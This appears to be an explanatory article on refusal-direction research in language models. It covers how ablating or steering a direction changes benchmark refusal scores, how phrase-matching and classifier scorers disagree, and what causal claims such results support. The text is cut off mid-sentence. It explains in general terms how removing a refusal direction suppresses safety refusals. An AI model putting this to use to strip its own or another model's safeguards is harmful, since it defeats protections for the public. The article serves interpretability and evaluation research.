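# When Does an Intervention That Works on One Safety Benchmark Justify a Claim About Mechanism?

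## Interventions on language models and what a refusal benchmark measures

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions but refuse requests for harmful help, such as a phishing email or directions for making a weapon. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain behaviour such as refusal from the numbers inside the network. Their basic experiment is the intervention, in which they change some of those numbers, or the weights that produce them, and record how the output changes. For refusal, they usually record a rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) bases the claim in its title on experiments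 of this kind, and later work has both built on it and disputed it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then works on each token separately. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. One layer then does this:

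$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In its course notes on transformers, the Bau Lab credits the idea of the residual stream to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The idea suits intervention work because layers pass information to later layers through this sum, so if a researcher changes the stream at layer 10, every later layer works from the changed version.

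Chat models receive an instruction inside a chat template, which puts a marker before the instruction to open the user's turn, a marker after it to close that turn, and then a marker to open the assistant's turn. A system prompt, which holds general instructions from the developer, may come first. The template tokens after the instruction are identical for every request, but attention can carry information about the request into their residual streams. Arditi and colleagues therefore take their measurements at these positions, just before the answer begins.

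### Finding a direction and intervening on it

The values in the stream on a particular input are activations, and a direction is a vector in the same space. A common way to find one is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set $H$ of harmful instructions and a set $S$ of harmless ones, averages the activations at one layer and token position over each set, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

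Arditi and colleagues compared the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five usable positions yields 160. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced a quick estimate of refusal on 32 further harmful instructions, provided that adding it raised refusal on harmless instructions and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on them. The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect on refusal, which is how they chose it, although they computed it from the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used the same name for the contrast between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not.

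Two interventions use the direction. Directional ablation removes from an activation whatever component it has along $r$. With $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$ for the same direction at length one,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the extent of $x$ along $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token position, so that the direction disappears from the residual stream altogether. Activation addition does the opposite, at all positions but only in the layer that supplied the vector:

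$$x' = x + r$$

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also subtract a scaled version of the direction, $x' = x - \alpha\hat{r}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding or subtracting a scaled direction is called steering.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the average activation is $(5, 5)$ on harmful instructions and $(2, 1)$ on harmless ones. Their difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. An activation $x = (10, 5)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$ along $\hat{r}$. Ablation therefore subtracts $10 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)$ and leaves $(4, -3)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$ because $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$.

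In this example, the harmful average has a component of 7 along the ablated direction, and the harmless average has a component of 2. Ablation sets both components to zero, which moves both averages to $(0.8, -0.6)$. The averages become identical, but their component is now zero, which is not the value that harmless prompts normally have.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model. A researcher might run the model on a harmful request, store the activation at one layer and token, then run the model on a harmless request and overwrite the activation at the same place with the stored one. If the model now refuses the harmless request, the stored activation was enough to cause refusal in that setting. The patched value is one the model produced on a real input, whereas ablation and addition can create values that no ordinary prompt produces.

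### What goes into a refusal score

A refusal benchmark's score depends on its prompts, the template and system prompt around them, the decoding method (the rule for picking output tokens), and the scorer that labels the finished output.

Prompt sets differ in what they contain. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours, in ten categories, with a benign request on the same topic. One harmful item asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 400 text behaviours and 110 that come with an image. Half of the text behaviours are plain requests, and the rest concern copyrighted text or refer to an accompanying passage. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models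 refuse safe requests. Its 250 safe prompts resemble unsafe ones in wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts serve as contrasts.

Two other datasets are used often in this research, although neither measures refusal. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) contains 52,000 instruction-following examples, from which researchers draw their harmless requests. WMDP uses four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) count 4,157 questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, while the version that Epifantsev and colleagues used has 3,668. A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not make a model unsafe. The score does not show whether the model would refuse the same question in open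 form, and the multiple-choice format itself affects refusal.

Whether a model refuses can depend as much on the surrounding text as on the request. Röttger and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on their safe prompts with and without its original system prompt. The model fully refused 38% of them with the system prompt and 14% without it, although the weights were the same.

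Many studies generate responses by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), up to some maximum length. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of tokens generated, success rates computed by searching for refusal phrases changed by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench's default is 150. Epifantsev and colleagues sampled up to 256 tokens at random from the model's probabilities and ran each open-ended prompt eight or ten times.

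The scorer deserves the most suspicion. The simplest kind, phrase matching, searches the output for stock refusals. Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count an output as a refusal if it contains any of them. Another kind of scorer, the harm classifier, is a separate language model that judges the output's content. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues use alongside their phrase list, labels an output safe or unsafe against eleven categories of harm. Classifiers apply different standards. HarmBench's classifier counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, for example, the malicious code would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep a model's competence separate from its safeguards.

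Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the opposite choice. Their benchmark has 313 prompts and a scorer that measures how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions. A judging model decides whether the output is a refusal (1) or not (0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

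These scorers can disagree widely about the same output. Suppose the request is for a phishing email, and a model under intervention writes: "Sure! Here is the email: the bank the customer is Tuesday, Tuesday of the the account." Phrase matching would count this as a failure of the safeguard because it contains no refusal phrase. A harm classifier would most likely call it safe because it contains nothing harmful. StrongREJECT would score it at or near 0, the same as a flat refusal. The reverse also occurs, since a model may open with an apology and then comply. Phrase matching counts that answer as a refusal, while a harm classifier counts it as unsafe. For this sort of reason, Röttger and colleagues labelled outputs by hand and used a separate category for partial refusals. When the system prompt was present, more than a fifth of Llama-2's answers to safe prompts fell into that category.

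The newer scorers agree with human judgement more often than phrase matching does. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and added 100 benign examples from XSTest. Agreement with the resulting labels was 56.0% for phrase matching, 87.7% for Llama Guard 2, and 90.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with a suitable prompt. Phrase matching mostly erred by counting harmless cases as successful jailbreaks, which it did for 64.2% of them. Souly and colleagues found the same bias in 1,361 responses with human labels, where phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank jailbreak methods in the wrong order.

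A scorer's accuracy depends on the outputs it scores. The HarmBench classifier showed almost no bias on Souly and colleagues' data, but it agreed with the experts only 78.3% of the time on Chao and colleagues' data. Chao and colleagues traced many of its false alarms to the benign XSTest examples. Both comparisons used outputs produced by jailbreak prompts, and outputs from a model with altered activations may fail in other ways.

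### The benchmark effect

Once all of these parts are fixed, the result of an intervention comes down to one number. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the benchmark's prompts, $y_i$ the model's output on prompt $p_i$ without the intervention, $y_i'$ its output with the intervention, and $s$ the scorer. The benchmark effect is the average change in score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,s(p_i, y_i') - s(p_i, y_i)\,\big]$$

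If phrase matching finds 96 refusals among 100 outputs before an ablation and 11 after it, $\Delta$ is $-0.85$. But if most of the 85 new non-refusals are garbled, the average StrongREJECT score for the same outputs might rise by only 0.10. Published results also use different scorers, so two results "on JailbreakBench" may share only the 100 prompts. Chao and colleagues score the responses with Llama-3 70B, Arditi and colleagues with a phrase list and Llama Guard 2, and Wollschläger and colleagues with a StrongREJECT judge. Wollschläger and colleagues then switch to phrase matching when they test whether adding a direction makes the model refuse 128 harmless Alpaca instructions, so their two sets of results are on different scales.

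An average also does not show which prompts changed. A $\Delta$ of $-0.40$ could mean that the intervention eliminates refusal for requests about fraud and malware and does nothing elsewhere, or that it has a patchy effect on every topic. The standard error does not distinguish these cases. For a refusal rate of one half on 100 prompts, it is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, which measures how much the rate would vary across fresh samples from the benchmark's prompt distribution, but not how it would change on prompts from a different distribution.

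The formula does not refer to layers, directions or the residual stream, so $\Delta$ alone does not identify the mechanism that produced it. A $\Delta$ of $-0.85$ could come from a model that normally uses the ablated direction to decide whether to refuse. It could equally come from a model in which the ablation damages something else that refusal depends on, or pushes the activations so far from their usual values that the model starts its answers differently.

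## What a claim about mechanism says beyond a measured effect

A benchmark effect is a fact about a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher who explains how the model refuses is also making a claim about its internal parts, and that claim can be false even when the measured effect is real. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science have studied what such claims commit a scientist to, mostly using examples from biology.

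### Mechanisms, interventions and invariance

In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and an end condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that philosophers have broadly adopted, in which a mechanism is a set of parts that bring about some phenomenon through their activities and arrangement. In a transformer, the parts might be certain attention steps and MLPs. Their activities would be reading from and writing to the residual stream, and their arrangement would include the order of the layers.

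On either definition, a mechanism is always for something, so researchers have to define refusal before they can look for its mechanism. In practice, the definition comes from the scorer. Phrase matching counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock apology, while StrongREJECT looks for the absence of useful harmful content. Different parts of the model might be responsible for these two behaviors.

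A claim about mechanism must also describe something inside the system. Philosophers call a description a "phenomenal model" if it covers only a system's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them. Even an accurate graph of refusal rate against steering strength is only a phenomenal model. An account that names internal parts can still fall short if it describes how a model could produce refusals (a "how-possibly model") rather than how the model being studied produces them.

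On James Woodward's theory of causation, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the other relevant variables stay fixed. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote Woodward's four conditions on an intervention. It must cause X to change, override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of any cause of Y that bypasses X.

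Whether directional ablation meets these conditions depends on what X is. Suppose Y is the refusal score and X is the component of the activations along $r$, at every layer and position. Ablation sets X to zero for every prompt and edits nothing else, so it is a clean intervention on X. Suppose instead that X is whether the model represents the request as harmful. If the component along $r$ also carries information about the request's tone, the ablation is a confounded intervention on X, because it removes that information too and Y may fall as a result.

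Woodward also requires the relationships within a mechanism to be invariant, meaning that they still hold when someone intervenes on their variables. Invariance comes in degrees, and Woodward points out that a generalisation can be invariant within one domain and have exceptions outside it. This matters in practice for activation edits, because a rule that describes how later layers behave on ordinary prompts may not hold for the unusual values an edit can create.

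### Testing whether a part belongs to the mechanism

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Under this test, a part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. To find out whether a particular sensory neuron belongs to the mechanism, a biologist can silence the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, stimulate it and see whether the worm reverses without a touch, and touch the worm's head while recording from the neuron.

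Work on refusal directions follows the same pattern. Ablation corresponds to silencing the neuron, activation addition to stimulating it, and measuring the component along $r$ on harmful and harmless requests to recording from it. But for a difference-in-means direction, the recording result is partly automatic. Because $r$ is the difference between two averages, those averages must differ along $r$ on the prompts used to compute it. The measurement is therefore a test only when it uses new prompts.

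Baumgartner and Gebharter object that mutual manipulability, taken literally, is impossible to satisfy. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched because certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes, since the activity of the cells makes up the folding. Touching the leaf therefore changes both together, rather than changing the cells through the folding. That breaks Woodward's condition that an intervention on X must affect Y only through X. An intervention that reaches its effect along two or more causal paths is called fat-handed. If every intervention on a whole is fat-handed with respect to its parts, Craver's test can never show that anything is part of a mechanism.

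Woodward loosened his definitions in 2011 to allow such interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter add that a cause must be able to change before its effect does. A part and its whole change together, so neither counts as causing the other. This creates a second problem, because every intervention that satisfies the test, whether it starts from the part or from the whole, counts as a common cause of changes in both. The observed correlations would look the same if part and whole had no further connection. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose to keep looking for something that changes the whole without changing any of the proposed parts. If repeated searches fail, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole. The evidence is inductive, so a later experiment could always overturn that conclusion.

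Bert Leuridan replies by accepting that parts and wholes cause each other, but most philosophers of mechanism find that too strange. Another reply is that a component belongs to a set of conditions that are together enough for the phenomenon to occur, but would not be enough without it. Craver and colleagues deny that anyone intervenes on a whole. On their view, the biologist who touches the worm's head intervenes on the input to a process, records the neuron partway through, and observes the movement at the end. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim, and together they show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the movement.

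This last reply suits language models well. A researcher changes the prompt, reads an intermediate activation and scores the output text, so the puzzle about intervening on wholes does not arise. But an intervention can still be fat-handed in a more ordinary way, when one edit changes two separate variables and either could affect the output. Arditi and colleagues, for example, ablated a direction at every layer and position, which changed a great many activations at once. The resulting drop in refusal cannot by itself show that the component at any particular layer and position was responsible.

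Craver and colleagues add an equally important requirement, that the values an experimenter imposes on a part overlap with the values it takes when the process runs normally. Touching the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme artificial stimulation can kill the neuron, but it doesn't follow that touching the head kills the neuron. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding $r$ raises the harmless average's component along $\hat{r}$ from 2 to 7, the harmful average, whereas ablation sets it to 0, below both averages. Unless some ordinary prompts have components near 0, the addition result is better evidence about normal processing than the ablation result, even if ablation changes the score more.

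Passing all these tests is sufficient evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, but a part that fails one may still belong to it. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no measurable effect even though both were working. Other parts are standing conditions, which a system needs in order to work but which don't control what it does. A bicycle needs the shell that holds its pedal axle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by adjusting the shell. A language model also has parts that it needs to give any coherent answer. Removing one would lower a refusal rate measured by phrase matching, because the model would produce noise instead of refusals, but it would reveal little about why the model refuses one request and answers another.

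### Five claims of increasing strength

Researchers can draw at least five conclusions from an intervention that changes a refusal score. The table orders them by the strength of the claim.

| Claim | What it says about a refusal direction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark claim | Ablating or adding the direction changes the score on this benchmark. | A rerun with the same prompts, template, decoding and scorer shows no change beyond chance. |
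| Control claim | The direction is a dependable control handle on refusal within a stated range of conditions. | The intervention fails, or ruins the output, somewhere in that range. |
| Mediator claim | The model normally uses the component along the direction to get from a request to a refusal. | In unmodified runs, the component does not vary with the request, or its normal variation has no influence on refusal. |
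| Concept claim | The component represents a named concept, such as harmfulness. | When the concept and something correlated with it come apart, the component follows the correlate. |
| General-mechanism claim | The model refuses this way in general, or has no other way to refuse. | Some refusals come about by a route that does not use the component. |

The claim that an intervention changed a benchmark score can be true even if the model's outputs are garbled. If phrase matching counts garbled outputs as non-refusals, the score did change, but it would be a mistake to describe the change as harmful compliance. The claim would also hold if a random direction of the same length had the same effect, although the researcher would then have no reason to single out the original direction.

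The control claim is that an effect is invariant across some range of conditions, so the range has to be stated. If a researcher claims control only over English requests in the standard chat template, a steering failure in another language doesn't count against the claim. If no range is stated, it is unclear which failures would. Selection diagrams and Daniel Steel's work on extrapolation address when an effect should carry over to a new population. Control is enough for some practical purposes, and a variable can provide it reliably without being a mediator. For example, pressing on a clock's minute hand reliably changes the displayed time, but the clock doesn't normally keep time that way.

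To test the mediator claim, a researcher needs unmodified runs as well as modified ones. If setting a component to zero stops refusal, but giving it the values it takes on harmless requests leaves every refusal in place, then zeroing it is probably doing damage, unless another route has taken over. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which audits published work for unstated assumptions, lists three that activation patching relies on. The components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric must reflect the property the claim is about. A large change in the score does not show that any of these assumptions holds.

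The concept claim is harder still, because many labels can fit the same data. A component that is high on 128 harmful instructions and low on 128 harmless ones might represent harm, illegality, an accusatory tone or the model's upcoming refusal. Testing the label requires prompts on which these differ. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, notes that a steering vector may mix several concepts, may be one of many that work, and may exploit shortcuts that the model's own computation does not use. Even a real concept may occupy several dimensions, so researchers with different datasets could each find a different direction that captures part of it. To support the stronger reading, the paper suggests testing whether the vector transfers to other distributions, whether its effects are specific, and whether interventions on it combine properly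 with the model's other computations.

The general-mechanism claim conflates generality, meaning that the mechanism produces refusal in every case the claim covers, with uniqueness, meaning that no other mechanism can produce it. One prompt type or model within the claim's scope that refuses by a different mechanism disproves generality. To disprove uniqueness, a critic has to show that refusal can occur without the first mechanism. Finding a second direction that also lowers refusal is not enough, because both directions might act on the same variable further downstream.

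Each claim asserts more than the one above it but doesn't always imply it. A component can be a mediator and still show no effect when a researcher removes it, because another component may compensate, as one kidney does when the other is removed. The mediator claim can then be true even though the corresponding benchmark claim about ablation is false.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level is not generally enough to answer questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal. In their notation, $\mathbf{x}$ is a prompt, $\mathbf{h}$ is an internal representation, and $\mathbf{y}$ is the output, here either refusal or compliance.

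At the level of association, the question is whether the representation predicts refusal in ordinary runs:

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{h}) \neq p(\mathbf{y})$$

Being able to decode refusal from a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ does not show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both $\mathbf{h}$ and the output, just as falling air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the weather.

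At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the representation to a chosen value $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and lets the rest of the computation run. Pearl's $do$ operator marks the difference between setting a value and merely observing it:

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid do(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}})) \quad \text{compared with} \quad p(\mathbf{y})$$

A difference here supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It supports the benchmark claim by itself, and it can support the control claim if the conditions are varied enough. Joshi and colleagues state that it does not justify calling the result *the* refusal mechanism or expecting it to hold for new jailbreaks.

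A counterfactual question concerns a single case that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak prompt $\mathbf{x}_0$ produced the representation $\mathbf{h}_0$ and the model complied. The counterfactual question is which replacement $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ for $\mathbf{h}_0$ would have made the output $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \tilde{\mathbf{h}}}(\mathbf{x}_0)$ a refusal. An answer applies to that one run. Extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

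Besides asking the question at the right level, a researcher needs evidence that rules out every answer but one. This requirement is called identification. Two accounts of a model's internals may predict the same results for every intervention the researcher has performed, and more prompts of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

### Two routes to refusal

A toy model with two internal routes shows how this can happen. Route A switches on when a request contains openly dangerous words, and route B switches on when the request's purpose is harmful, however mild the wording. The model refuses if either route is on. In a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts, 60 switch on both routes, 30 only A, and 10 only B, so the model refuses all 100 without intervention.

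| Intervention | Refusals out of 100 | Benchmark effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Switch off A | 70 | −0.30 |
| Switch off B | 90 | −0.10 |
| Switch off both | 0 | −1.00 |

Switching on either A or B during a harmless request makes the model refuse, so each is sufficient for refusal. Neither is the only mechanism, and neither is necessary in general, because the model still refuses most prompts with either one off. A researcher who found A first and tested it only by switching it on would see the model refuse every harmless prompt, and could easily conclude that A was how the model refuses.

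The separate effects of −0.30 and −0.10 sum to −0.40, but the joint effect is −1.00. The remaining −0.60 comes from the 60 prompts on which either route alone is enough to produce the behavior. An experimenter who removes components one at a time will miss it.

The measured effect of removing A also depends on which prompts the benchmark contains. The effect would be −1.00 if all 100 prompts switched on only A, and 0 if all 100 switched on both routes. The model and the intervention are the same in both cases, but the first result would suggest that A is the whole mechanism and the second that A does nothing.

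In a second toy model, B is a backup. On the 60 prompts that switch on both routes in the first model, B now stays off unless someone disables A. In both models, removing either route alone leaves refusal intact on these prompts, removing both abolishes it, and forcing either route on during a harmless request produces refusal. No combination of these interventions and output scores can distinguish the models, even though B is active on all 60 prompts in the first and plays no part in normal processing in the second. Measuring B's activation during an unmodified run would distinguish them. The example also shows why Lin and Liu worry about dormant circuits, since disabling A to measure its contribution turns B on.

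Finally, suppose that both routes write their signals along a single direction in the residual stream, and later layers produce a refusal when the component along it is high. Ablating that direction would eliminate refusal on all 100 prompts. The direction would be a mediator, and the model could not refuse without it. But it would still be false, as a general account, to say that the model refuses by detecting dangerous words or that it refuses by detecting harmful purposes. Ablating one direction could eliminate refusal completely under several different upstream computations.

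### Does necessity require a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues place necessity at Pearl's third level. They define a set of components $S$ as necessary for the output on a particular prompt if setting $S$ to zero would have changed that output. They argue that intervention experiments cannot establish this, because those experiments show only average changes across prompts.

A researcher can see how an intervention changes a language model's output on a single prompt by running that prompt with and without the intervention. Medicine doesn't allow this comparison, because a patient who took a drug cannot also be observed at the same moment without it, and unrecorded facts about the patient may have affected the outcome. With greedy decoding, the weights, the prompt and the intervention fix a language model's output, apart from small numerical differences between hardware runs. In the toy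 model, running each prompt both ways shows that A is necessary for 30 particular prompts and unnecessary for the other 70. The benchmark effect of −0.30 matches that share in size because switching A off never turns compliance into refusal in this model.

When a model's responses are sampled at random, the effect of an ablation on a single response can depend on the sampling procedure. Suppose an ablation lowers the chance of refusal from 0.6 to 0.4, and the software picks each outcome by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, which is 0.7 both times. If refusal always occupies the bottom of the range, the model complies before and after the ablation. If the software lists the more likely outcome first, refusal occupies the range from 0 to 0.6 before the ablation and from 0.6 to 1 after it, so the model first complies and then refuses. Both procedures give the same refusal rates, but the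 ablation changes this response only under the second. Fixing the random seed therefore gives an answer that holds only for one sampling procedure.

Even with greedy decoding, the result of removing S can depend on how the researcher removes it. "Without S" might mean with its activation set to zero, to its average over all prompts, or to its value on a matching harmless request. These choices can produce different outputs, and the word "necessary" doesn't specify which one to use. The result can also depend on what else the researcher holds fixed. In the toy model with a backup route, disabling A leaves refusal intact if B is free to respond, but ends refusal if the researcher holds B in its original "off" state. Both results are correct, but the first shows that the model can refuse without A, while the second shows that A was producing the refusal in the original run. This is why Joshi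 and colleagues say that necessity needs a structural model specifying what is held fixed. Their open questions include when activation patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual.

The more serious gap is between activations and concepts. A safety researcher may want to know whether the model would have refused a request if it had not represented the request as harmful. The researcher can rerun the prompt with any activation set to any value, but must first know which change removes the representation of harm and leaves everything else about the request unchanged. A same-prompt ablation assumes that the researcher already knows which change to make, and repeating it on more prompts does not identify that change.

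## When a causal effect measured in one population holds in another

Researchers who say that ablating a direction controls refusal usually intend the claim to cover requests that nobody has tested. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a drug trial in one city to predict the drug's effect in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that earlier writing on the problem mostly listed "threats", or reasons why a result might not carry over, and rarely stated the assumptions under which it would. They supply such assumptions, and call a causal effect transportable if researchers can compute it for a target population by combining experiments in a source population with purely observational data from the target.

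### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Each variable's value is a function of the variables that point to it and of unmeasured background factors. Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ means assuming that a change in $Z$ would not affect $Y$ if $Y$'s other causes stayed the same.

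Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment $X$ on an outcome $Y$ in every age group $Z$. The investigators want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the investigators can weight the age-specific results from Los Angeles by the ages of New Yorkers:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

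The asterisks mark quantities for New York. The first factor in the sum comes from the trial, and the second requires only a count of New Yorkers by age, so nobody has to repeat the trial.

Pearl and Bareinboim add selection variables to the diagram to show where two populations might differ. A selection variable $S$ has an arrow into a variable whose function or background factors may differ between the populations. In the example, $S$ points to age but not to the outcome. The missing arrow represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both populations. An analyst who didn't know how the populations differed would have to add a selection variable for every variable in the diagram, and could then learn nothing about one population from the other.

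The formula is valid if the treatment does not affect $Z$ and if

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Z, X) \quad \text{once the arrows into } X \text{ are gone.}$$

The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ stands for independence. Here it means that once an analyst knows a person's $Z$ and the treatment an experimenter gave them, knowing their city does not help predict the outcome. The arrows into $X$ disappear because the experimenter, not the patient, decides who receives the treatment.

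Choosing $Z$ takes causal knowledge. Suppose both studies recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill varies with age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers have higher skill. If that is because they acquire it younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the average effect in Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the investigators need to reweight by age, which they cannot do. Both explanations fit the same data on skill, treatment and outcome, so the investigators cannot tell from those data which formula is right.

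### When only the effects have to match

Pearl and Bareinboim's condition requires the outcomes within each value of $Z$ to match across populations both with and without the treatment. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) describes a weaker condition for analysts who want only the size of the effect, in which only the average effect within each value of $Z$ has to match. The paper gives the example of codeine, whose side effects might differ between Norway and Japan because the two countries have different variants of a gene involved in processing the drug. If codeine multiplies the risk by the same factor in Norwegians and Japanese with the same variant, an analyst can adjust for the variant, even if the risk without codeine differs between the countries.

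Whether two effects match depends on whether they are measured as differences or as ratios. Suppose a model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests in one benchmark and 85% in another, and an ablation lowers these rates to 15% and 5%. The drop is 80 percentage points in both, but the model keeps 16% of its refusals in the first benchmark and 6% in the second. In a third benchmark, where the model refuses only 60% of requests before the ablation, a drop of 80 points is impossible.

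The share of refusals that the ablation removes might still be the same on that third benchmark. Huitfeldt and colleagues define similar quantities for medicine, based on how many people's outcomes would change if they took a drug. Estimating those quantities in medicine requires strong assumptions, but with greedy decoding a researcher can run every prompt with and without the ablation and count how many outcomes change.

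Huitfeldt and colleagues add that a convincing argument that an effect is stable beyond the observed data often needs explicit assumptions about the process that generates the outcomes. They also note that the literature contains few examples of such processes. When the outcome is whether a model refuses a request, the process that generates it is the model's mechanism for refusal.

### One model, many prompts

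With the weights, template, decoding method and scorer fixed, an intervention has its own effect on every prompt. If the output on prompt $x$ changes from $y(x)$ to $y'(x)$, that effect is the change in the score $s$:

$$t(x) = s(x, y'(x)) - s(x, y(x))$$

If the software samples its outputs at random, $t(x)$ is the difference between the two expected scores. A benchmark effect is the average of $t(x)$ with equal weight on every prompt in the benchmark. For any prompt distribution $P$, the average effect is

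$$\Delta_P = \sum_x P(x)\,t(x)$$

A new prompt set $Q$ changes the weights from $P(x)$ to $Q(x)$ and leaves $t$ alone. Two benchmarks can therefore give very different results even though the intervention would have the same effect on any given prompt in either of them. In a selection diagram, $S$ would point only to the prompt:

$$S \to \text{prompt} \to \text{output} \leftarrow \text{intervention}$$

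Conditioning on the entire prompt would satisfy Pearl and Bareinboim's condition, since nothing else about the benchmark affects the output. But this does not help predict the effect on a new benchmark, because the researcher knows $t(x)$ only for the old prompts and the new benchmark has different ones. Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target must also occur in the source.

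To get overlap, a researcher can group prompts by features $Z$ that both benchmarks share, such as topic or framing. The effect on the new benchmark is then

$$\Delta_Q = \sum_z Q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[t(x) \mid z] = \sum_z Q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_P[t(x) \mid z]$$

The first equality is always true. The second is Huitfeldt and colleagues' weaker condition, that the average effect within each group is the same in both benchmarks. It could fail if, for instance, the new benchmark's fictional requests are longer than the old one's and length affects $t(x)$. Splitting the groups further by length would fix this, but each group would then contain fewer prompts and some might contain none.

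Whether the reweighting works also depends on how a benchmark's compilers chose its prompts. Pearl and Bareinboim consider only differences that arise in nature, not those created when researchers sample one population by different criteria. The reweighting still works if the compilers chose prompts by features included in $Z$. It can fail if they kept only prompts that some model had refused, because the prompts left in each group would then be unusually likely to produce a refusal before any intervention.

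Instead of forming groups, a researcher can weight each prompt individually. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, do this for the effect of a text's features, such as its sentiment, on human readers. Applied to $t(x)$, their method would give

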